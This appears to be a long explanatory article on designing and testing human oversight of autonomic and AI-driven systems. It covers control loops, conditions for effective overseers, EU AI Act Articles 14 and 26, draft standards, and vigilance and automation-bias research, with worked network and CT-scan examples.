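# Designing and testing human oversight of autonomic and AI-driven systems

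## What is human oversight of an autonomic or AI-driven system?

Human oversight means deliberately monitoring an automated system and intervening in it to reduce the risk of harm. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. An autonomic system manages itself by measuring its own condition, deciding what to change and making the change without waiting for a person. This makes oversight harder because the overseer has to answer for actions that may be over before anyone has looked at them.

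Autonomic and AI-driven systems vary in how much they do without human involvement. A network controller, for example, is software that monitors traffic on a company's data network and moves it to other links when a link fails or fills up. It acts within seconds, and nobody approves the individual changes. Another example is a hospital AI tool that analyses computed tomography (CT) scans of the head, marks regions that look like bleeding and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. The tool does not treat patients, and a doctor reads the scan and signs the report.

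### The autonomic loop

Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced the term "autonomic" to computing in March 2001. He borrowed it from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. That October IBM published a manifesto warning that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), then described a possible alternative in which computers manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level goals.

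Kephart and Chess divided self-management into four functions. A self-configuring system installs and connects its own components according to policies that people have written. A self-optimising system keeps adjusting its own settings, which may number in the hundreds in a large database product. A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults, and a self-protecting system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from part to part. Kephart and Chess expected the boundaries between these functions to blur. In one of their illustrations, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five new modules, detects within minutes that three of them produce faulty output, and goes back to the old version. It then uses log files to identify the module responsible. A person becomes involved only at the last step, when the system sends a ticket to a software developer.

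All four functions use the same design. An autonomic manager controls a managed element, such as a server, a database or a set of network links. The manager monitors the element, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at every step. Engineers abbreviate this cycle as MAPE-K. It is a closed loop because it repeats without human approval.

This example, with invented figures, shows one turn of the network controller's loop. Two links of equal size, north and south, join a head office to a data centre, and the controller's goal is to keep each below 80 per cent of its capacity. It monitors the links by collecting traffic counts from the routers every ten seconds, and the latest counts show north at 95 per cent and south at 30. It analyses these figures by comparing them with the goal and with earlier readings, which show a lasting overload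 rather than a brief burst. Its knowledge includes a map of the network, each link's capacity and a rule that payroll traffic must stay on north. It therefore plans to move the video calls and nightly backups to south, which should leave north at 65 per cent and south at 60. It executes the plan by sending new forwarding rules to the routers. Ten seconds later, the next readings show whether the plan worked.

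No step in that cycle checks whether the knowledge is accurate. If a technician halved the capacity of the south link last week and forgot to update the record, the controller would still carry out each step correctly, but it would load the link to 120 per cent of its actual capacity and calls would drop.

Real networks also nest such loops. *Autonomic network engineering for the self-managing Future Internet (AFI)* (2018), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes an architecture with decision-making elements at four levels, from a single protocol to the whole network, and a governance interface for the human operator. An overseer who monitors the top loop may therefore see little of what the lower ones are doing.

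### Automatic, autonomic and AI-driven

*Autonomic Networking* (Behringer, Pritikin and colleagues, 2015), a document of the Internet Research Task Force, distinguishes "autonomic" from "automatic", though the words are close in ordinary speech. An automatic process, such as a start-up script, follows steps that people wrote in advance and may have to rewrite when the environment changes. An autonomic function adapts by itself, under a high-level policy that network engineers call intent (the document's example is "optimize my network for energy efficiency"). By this definition, the established routing protocols OSPF and IS-IS, which contain no AI and let routers find new paths around a failure, already count as autonomic.

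"AI-driven" refers to where the decision rule came from. In an AI-driven system, a model has learned the rule from data, whereas in older software an engineer wrote it. The CT tool is AI-driven but hardly autonomic, since it does not monitor the effects of its flags and correct itself. The network controller is autonomic whether or not it uses a learned model. Many people who run networks seem ready for controllers that do. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) reports that figure from a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by Cisco, which sells networking equipment.

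A learned model can serve at any step of the MAPE-K loop, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) sorts the research on generative models by those steps. An agent built on a language model also runs, as a whole, in a similar loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it meets a stop condition.

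An AI-driven system's decisions can be harder for an overseer to explain than a rule-based system's. When a rule-based controller reroutes traffic, an engineer can trace the decision to a threshold and a line of code, which isn't possible with a learned planner. The planner's behaviour can also get worse without any change to the software, because its inputs change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists changes of scanner or patient population among the known causes of problems for the CT tool, along with scans blurred by movement and harmless calcifications. It adds that the tool's stated confidence in a single output may be badly calibrated. A doctor who takes "95 per cent" at face value may then trust the tool too much.

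One response is to add a fixed check on the model's plans before the system carries them out. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) criticises the classic loop for leaving planning and execution in the same plane of responsibility, and adds a validation step in a separate, deterministic layer. In the network controller, this layer could block any plan that loads a link beyond its rated capacity, regardless of the model's score. But it would not have stopped the bad reroute, because the recorded capacity was wrong.

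### What counts as oversight

Behringer and colleagues state explicitly that eliminating human operators is not a design goal of autonomic networks. They rank an administrator's setting on a particular device above intent, and intent above the function's default behaviour. They concede that critical systems such as nuclear plants sometimes follow the opposite philosophy, on the view that a well-defined algorithm is more reliable than a person in rare emergencies. Gil, Albert and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, hold that even fully autonomous cars and factory robots must explain their behaviour to people and let them override it.

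Oversight is more than permission to override, though. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor its operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues documented in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

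Under this definition, oversight must be "deliberate", so an organisation has to appoint overseers and train them. A colleague who happens to notice something odd is not an overseer. The word "sufficiently" allows for some remaining risk. The definition also measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a hospital cannot meet the standard just by showing that a radiologist signed every report.

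Researchers still disagree about how far oversight extends. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes engineering decisions from oversight, even when the overseer makes them. Gaube and colleagues count retraining and redesign as interventions. If a safety officer noticed over several weeks that the CT tool was missing more bleeds on a new scanner and had the vendor retrain the tool, Gaube and colleagues would call that oversight, while Sterz and colleagues would call it engineering. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is narrower than both accounts in one respect, because it concerns oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use.

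Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task layer, which is the work the AI system does or supports, from the oversight layer, which monitors that work and intervenes. For the CT tool, they describe the two layers roughly as follows.

| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect acute bleeding in a head scan and give a diagnosis | Correct diagnostic errors from the AI and fix workflow problems |
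| Technology | The AI tool, with its marked regions and probability scores | Software that records diagnoses for audit or flags possible misdiagnoses |
| People | Radiologists and emergency clinicians who read scans and decide on treatment | A senior radiologist who audits decisions; a safety officer who watches for drift |
| Organisation | Clinical protocols, the image archive, rules for using the AI | Time set aside for review, lines of communication, division of duties |

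The oversight layer can work at several speeds. A radiologist who rejects a tool's false flag protects one patient. Senior radiologists and safety staff look at error patterns over weeks or months and can restrict or suspend the tool, while regulators and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer can also approve each action beforehand, watch live or review afterwards.

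The layers describe roles, and one person can fill two of them. In the detailed version of the CT case, the reporting radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it in real time. That saves staff, but the two duties can conflict, because a radiologist with a turnaround target has a reason to accept the tool's output quickly. Gaube and colleagues found a related problem when they applied their template to hiring. Writing down the roles revealed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the work to the other. They also applied the template to air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. All of these were documentation exercises by the co-authors, so they support using the template to find gaps on paper, but they did not measure its effect on actual harm.

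### Three aims, each harder than the last

Oversight can reduce harm in several ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank by difficulty. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a scan never reaches the AI server, the radiologist reads it unaided. Even handover can be difficult. An aircraft's autopilot switches off when the plane leaves a set range of flight conditions, and Behringer and colleagues report the worry that this is the worst possible moment, because the pilots are under stress and do not fully understand the situation.

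Detecting errors is harder for the overseer, because the system is running normally and gives no sign that anything is wrong. The overseer has to notice that a "bleed" the system marked is a calcification, or that a scan it left unmarked shows a real bleed, and then decide whether to override the system.

The most demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to accept correct outputs as well as catch errors, so error detection can succeed while synergy fails. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 contain bleeding, of which the tool flags 90 and misses 10. The radiologist catches 8 of the 10 misses but also dismisses 12 of the 90 correct flags. As a result, 14 patients go home with an undetected bleed, four more than if the radiologist had accepted all the tool's outputs.

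### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the person overseeing the system. They argue that this person can reliably reduce risk if and only if four conditions hold, and that any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What this requires depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. If the robot's stop button does not work, a worker may foresee an injury, know how to prevent it and want to do so, but pressing the button has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and they say the same of workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default.

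Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. For example, the network controller might announce a reroute and give the engineer on duty five seconds to block it. The block works, but five seconds is too short to find out whether the reroute is a repair or a mistake, so the engineer can only guess.

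Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Boredom and severe lack of sleep both destroy it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, which is a fault in the job rather than the person.

Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist overseer of the admissions tool who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Intentions can also be unfitting without ill will. A personnel manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates has a motive to leave an unfair ranking alone if correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for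 Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that interface designers can do little about bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the work more motivating and satisfying.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that denies its overseers the means to act therefore has little ground for blaming them afterwards. Overseers in that position seem to sense this. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. These self-reports do not show that a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

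The four conditions rest on conceptual argument. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the account can adapt to different settings, and they leave open how much of each condition is enough. At Dagstuhl, Langer and Sterz presented three conditions, with "control and power" as a single item. The list is most useful for diagnosing failed oversight. An investigator can check which condition was missing, and each usually calls for a different repair (a working button, a better display, shorter shifts, another person).

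### Why confidence, testability and intervention depend on one another

Whether an overseer can meet these conditions depends heavily on how engineers built and tested the system. Suppose they cut each link in the network, one at a time, and the controller rerouted traffic correctly each time. This evidence supports confidence in how the controller handles single failures, but they have learned nothing about two links failing together. They also cannot test everything, because such a system has limited testability, which is how far people can put it into chosen conditions and judge the result. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system with the size and complexity of a real one.

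So the engineers set operating limits. The controller may act alone when one link fails, but when two fail, it must keep its current routes and call the overseer. A person now handles the cases the tests didn't cover, which helps only if the intervention works. The engineers therefore also have to test the alarm, the override and the return to earlier routes with someone at the console. These steps must fit within the time budget, which is the interval between the first detectable sign of a fault and the resulting harm.

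A reliable way to reverse changes in turn makes more testing possible. Kephart and Chess suggested trying new elements in live service alongside older ones that people already trust. Their hypothetical accounting system can install an upgrade before examining it because it can undo the upgrade. Without a way to reverse changes, a live trial of a double failure would put customers' traffic at risk, so few companies would run it and their confidence would not grow.

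Trust also affects how people intervene. An overseer who trusts the controller too much stops checking it, and one who trusts it too little blocks good reroutes. Over the years, trust affects how much the system is allowed to do. Kephart and Chess expected that as people's trust grew, software would move from gathering information to advising, and then to acting on lower-level decisions. But trust can grow faster than the evidence for it, because two quiet years will raise it even if no double failure occurred in that time. Each extension of the controller's authority leaves the overseer with less practice at taking over.

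Good test results can also mislead because engineers judge the controller against the goals people gave it. Kephart and Chess warned that autonomic systems, while greatly reducing human errors, would greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals. A controller whose only goal is to keep links below 80 per cent could pass every test and still move a hospital's emergency calls onto its least reliable link. Someone who knows what the network is for has to notice the move and be able to undo it.

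## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is among the most detailed legal rules on human oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes those as less specific. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It concerns the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the CT tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

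### Which systems must comply, and when

Neither party has to comply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies these rules from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. The CT tool belongs to this later group. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, points out that both dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count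 on another extension.

Many systems will stay outside the Act for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this rule by type and model, so a provider that sells one unit of a CT tool in June 2028 can go on selling the same unchanged model afterwards without meeting Article 14. Retraining the tool on new scans might or might not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so it will matter whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

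The amendment also lets the Commission limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, and until then medical device makers can't be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to them. AI in machinery, such as a factory robot, moves to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

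The network controller may fall outside the high-risk class. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components, which the amendment redefined as components that are intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, a system that only optimises performance or improves a service's efficiency has no safety function. A controller that balances traffic in an office network would therefore probably be exempt, but one that carries emergency calls could still qualify because its failure may endanger people.

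Appointing an overseer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Legal 500 reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems and do not consider it when deciding which systems are high-risk. The Commission had not adopted the final version by 20 November 2026.

### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text, which has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

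The second paragraph sets the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a hospital might start to skim scans because the CT tool did not flag them, although the provider sold it only for sorting the queue. If the provider could have foreseen this, it has to allow for it. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

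Under the third paragraph, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A measure for the deployer could be to have a second radiologist at a hospital reread a weekly sample of unflagged scans. In both cases the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on sale, so it can't leave a hospital to devise its own oversight from scratch.

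The article makes it difficult for a provider to hand everything to the deployer, even though the words "either one or both" might seem to allow it. The first paragraph requires a suitable design, and a deployer such as a hospital cannot add a stop function to software whose code it does not control.

### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph, the core of the article, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

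| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that movement blurs scans, and notice a run of missed bleeds on a new scanner |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on the output | Read an unflagged scan as carefully as a flagged one |
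| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the available tools and methods | Know what a score of 0.9 means for this hospital's patients |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Diagnose a bleed that the tool left unmarked |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Switch the tool off, so that scans return to their normal order and a radiologist still reads each one |

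Clause 4(b) requires only awareness of automation bias, whereas the other four clauses concern things an overseer can do. Someone can be fully aware of the bias and still give in to it. A warning in the manual and an hour of training might satisfy the clause's literal wording. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe automation bias as a concept from outside the law, and the duty to enable awareness of it as novel and difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a radiologist was aware of the bias during a night shift.

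The five abilities cover only some of the conditions Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Clauses 4(a) and 4(c) correspond to epistemic access, and 4(d) and 4(e) to causal power. Clause 4(b) touches on self-control, but none of the five clauses deals with the overseer's intentions.

Article 14 also never states that the overseer must have long enough to act. The engineer with five seconds to block a reroute could have all the listed abilities in some form and still be unable to use them in time. A regulator could argue that such a person is not really "enabled", but that argument would depend on how the regulator interprets the article.

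### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other features with a database, often from a distance and without their involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much this helps depends on whether the two people really work "separately". Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and always agrees with it, the rate stays at one in ten, and the second check adds work without catching any errors. A blurred image that misleads both people in the same way would also weaken the safeguard.

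The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Under Article 26, police who search recorded material for a suspect still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, and they generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

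### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise its own staff and resources as it chooses to carry out the provider's oversight measures. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

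Article 26 also requires deployers to intervene in some cases. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a safety officer finds that the CT tool misses bleeds on a new scanner, the deployer must therefore report the problem and suspend use rather than wait for the next quarterly report.

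The requirement for authority and support addresses a failure that has already happened. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers could formally override the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains that this power meant little in practice because they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Article 26, a deployer in this position would struggle to claim that its overseers had the necessary authority, even though the override function itself might easily have met Article 14.

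That case also shows a weakness in dividing the duties. Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers asymmetric. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls the workload, shift pattern and targets. If a radiologist accepts a wrong output because the hospital expects 80 reports a day, better software from the provider may not help much.

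### The draft European standard

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard on human oversight would therefore strongly influence what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

No harmonised standard for Article 14 was in place by early December 2026. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures aimed at making the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small drafting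 group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, a draft of EN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025) was still referring to that version in December 2025. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute released the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. No outcome seems to have been announced by early December. According to the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

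The published table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows which problems the drafters took up. Several go beyond the wording of Article 14:

- Under risk management there are clauses on "reaction timeframe", on overload and conflict, and on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention. The first deals with time, which Article 14 leaves out. The last acknowledges that some systems act too fast for anyone to step in.
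- Oversight measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Each has its own clause.
- A section on measures that the deployer carries out includes "limitations on residual risk", so the drafters evidently saw a need to limit something that Article 14(3) leaves open.
- The intervention functions are disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition, which follow clauses 4(d) and 4(e) closely.
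- For remote biometric identification, there are clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on the independence of the people who check them.

The most interesting heading is "Testing for automation bias", because Article 14 mentions only awareness. This suggests that the drafters did not think a warning was enough. The clause must be short, because both clauses on automation bias and the next topic start on page 21, while the rules for biometric systems run from page 24 to page 26. The heading also doesn't show who should run the test or what result would be good enough, and the committee may still change the clause in response to comments.

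Outsiders have few ways to follow this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. AESIA's guide lists it as a work in progress, but ISO and IEC published it in 2024. ISO/IEC 42105, planned guidance on human oversight, was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it should first check its status in ISO's catalogue. Following either document would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

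### Guidance without legal force

While the standard is unfinished, providers can use guides from public authorities. AESIA wrote its guide for companies in Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, where they prepare for the Act with advice from authorities. The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and illustrates its measures with a smart insulin pump and a system that awards social aid. AESIA recommends training that ends with an assessment, and recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. It also recommends a way to deactivate the system immediately, and a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes in a test environment to see whether people notice them.

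AESIA is stricter than the Act about when people should review a system's actions. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action beforehand, even when there are many, and it does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and reviewing afterwards. Article 14 states no such preference and requires only measures that suit the risk, autonomy and context. In AESIA's own example, the insulin pump proposes a dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient refills the pump only after that. This may be safe, but the pump no longer regulates anything by itself. The network controller could not work this way, because it receives a new reading every ten seconds and an engineer might have to approve up to 8,640 decisions a day.

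The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, is more sceptical. Its September 2025 guide covers automated decision-making with or without AI and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, such as the belief that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, or that an overseer can make up for a defective algorithm. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A hospital that followed this advice would oversee the CT tool more closely than the tool's limited official role suggests.

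The EDPS also adapts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. It replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that overseers must be able to override the system when appropriate, without fear of consequences from their employer. This shifts the focus from the overseer's state of mind to the workplace, and the guide's first recommendations concern working conditions and enough time for review. However, agency overlaps with the power to intervene, which is already on the list, and the list no longer has a separate condition for fatigue and boredom.

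According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also concluded, in a report of 14 September 2026, that merely having a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It said that someone who reviews an automated decision must be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. The committee called for an AI Bill, an independent statutory oversight body and prior approval of high-risk systems. These recommendations to the government are not currently binding. Even so, the committee's test is more demanding than clause 4(b), because it requires independent judgment, not just awareness that the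 judgment might not be independent.

### Must overseers succeed, or only have the means to?

Suppose the CT tool's provider supplies a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an easy way to override each flag. It then runs a study in which 20 radiologists each read scans with ten wrong outputs planted among them. They catch 60 of the 200 errors, or 30 per cent. Has the provider complied with Article 14?

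On one reading, the provider has complied with Article 14. Article 14(4) requires that overseers "are enabled" to do certain things, and Article 14(2) requires only that oversight "shall aim" to reduce risk. Neither sets a detection rate. The provider doesn't hire the radiologists or set their hours, and Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for their competence and training. It would be odd to hold the provider liable under Article 14 because a tired radiologist in another country missed a bleed.

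Supporters of this reading can also point to the amended Article 4, on AI literacy. It now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legal 500 describes this as an obligation of means rather than result. But the amendment can also be used against this reading, because the disclaimer applies only to Article 4, and the legislature did not add a similar one to Article 14 when it had the whole Act open for amendment.

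The other reading relies on the first paragraph, which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". If trained radiologists in realistic conditions miss 70 per cent of its errors, their oversight is hard to call effective. The listed abilities also support this reading, since the overseer must be enabled to "properly understand" the system and "correctly interpret" its output. When most competent users misread a display, the provider has not enabled them to read it correctly, whatever the manual contains. The EDPS likewise defines effective oversight by its tangible effect on outcomes, though it disclaims any legal authority for its guide.

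The wording favours the first reading for what happens in a particular hospital on a particular day, because nothing in Article 14 makes the provider guarantee every overseer's performance. The second reading is more convincing for the design as a whole. Whether people can oversee a system effectively is a question of fact, and a provider that has never watched anyone try has little basis for saying they can. On this reading, the 30 per cent result would not automatically prove a breach, because Article 14 sets no pass mark and the errors may have been unusually hard to see. But the provider would have to explain why the oversight was still adequate for the risk, or change the design.

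Authorities will find even this moderate version difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies effective human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. Courts have not had to choose between the readings, because the duties do not apply before December 2027. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. These guidelines, or the final text of the clause on testing for automation bias, could settle the matter earlier.

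## How well do people catch and correct machine errors?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people monitor machines, with mostly discouraging results. People who watch a machine that rarely fails soon become less attentive, and they miss rare faults more often than common ones. Wrong outputs can sway even experts, yet people also override correct ones. Some countermeasures help, but most of these take extra time or cause more false alarms.

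### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't automate. These tend to be the hard cases, and the designer may have given little thought to helping people with them.

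Operators of automated systems have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, but the skill needed to take over fades without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may be a beginner again, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot to switch off, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft.

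Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. If the network controller calls an engineer after a double failure, the engineer doesn't have that preparation time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The overseer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear how the overseer should decide what is acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might move a little more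 traffic off a failing link every hour, and the graphs would look normal until the other links were full.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in operator training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. For faults that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

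Bainbridge did not run an experiment herself. Her argument depends on other people's research, and much of it concerns attention.

### How attention declines

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In one of his laboratory tasks, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed and describe a robust decline in detections after the first half-hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* puts the typical decline within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

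Bainbridge took these studies to mean that nobody can monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This somewhat overstates the data, because people detect fewer signals over time but still detect some. The laboratory tasks were also simpler and duller than most real work, so a hospital shouldn't copy the half-hour figure directly into its shift plan.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from the background, become more reluctant to report signals they are unsure of, or simply stop looking. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly blamed reluctance. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, summarised by Klein and Feltmate, instead found a substantial loss in the ability to tell signals from the background. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still treats the cause as unexplained. The cause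 matters for design because an engineer who hesitates to report a fault needs an easy way to raise doubts, whereas one who has stopped looking needs an alarm.

### Why rare errors get through

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this prevalence effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, in which participants looked for tools in cluttered images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

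Even trained professionals miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent in a set where it was common.

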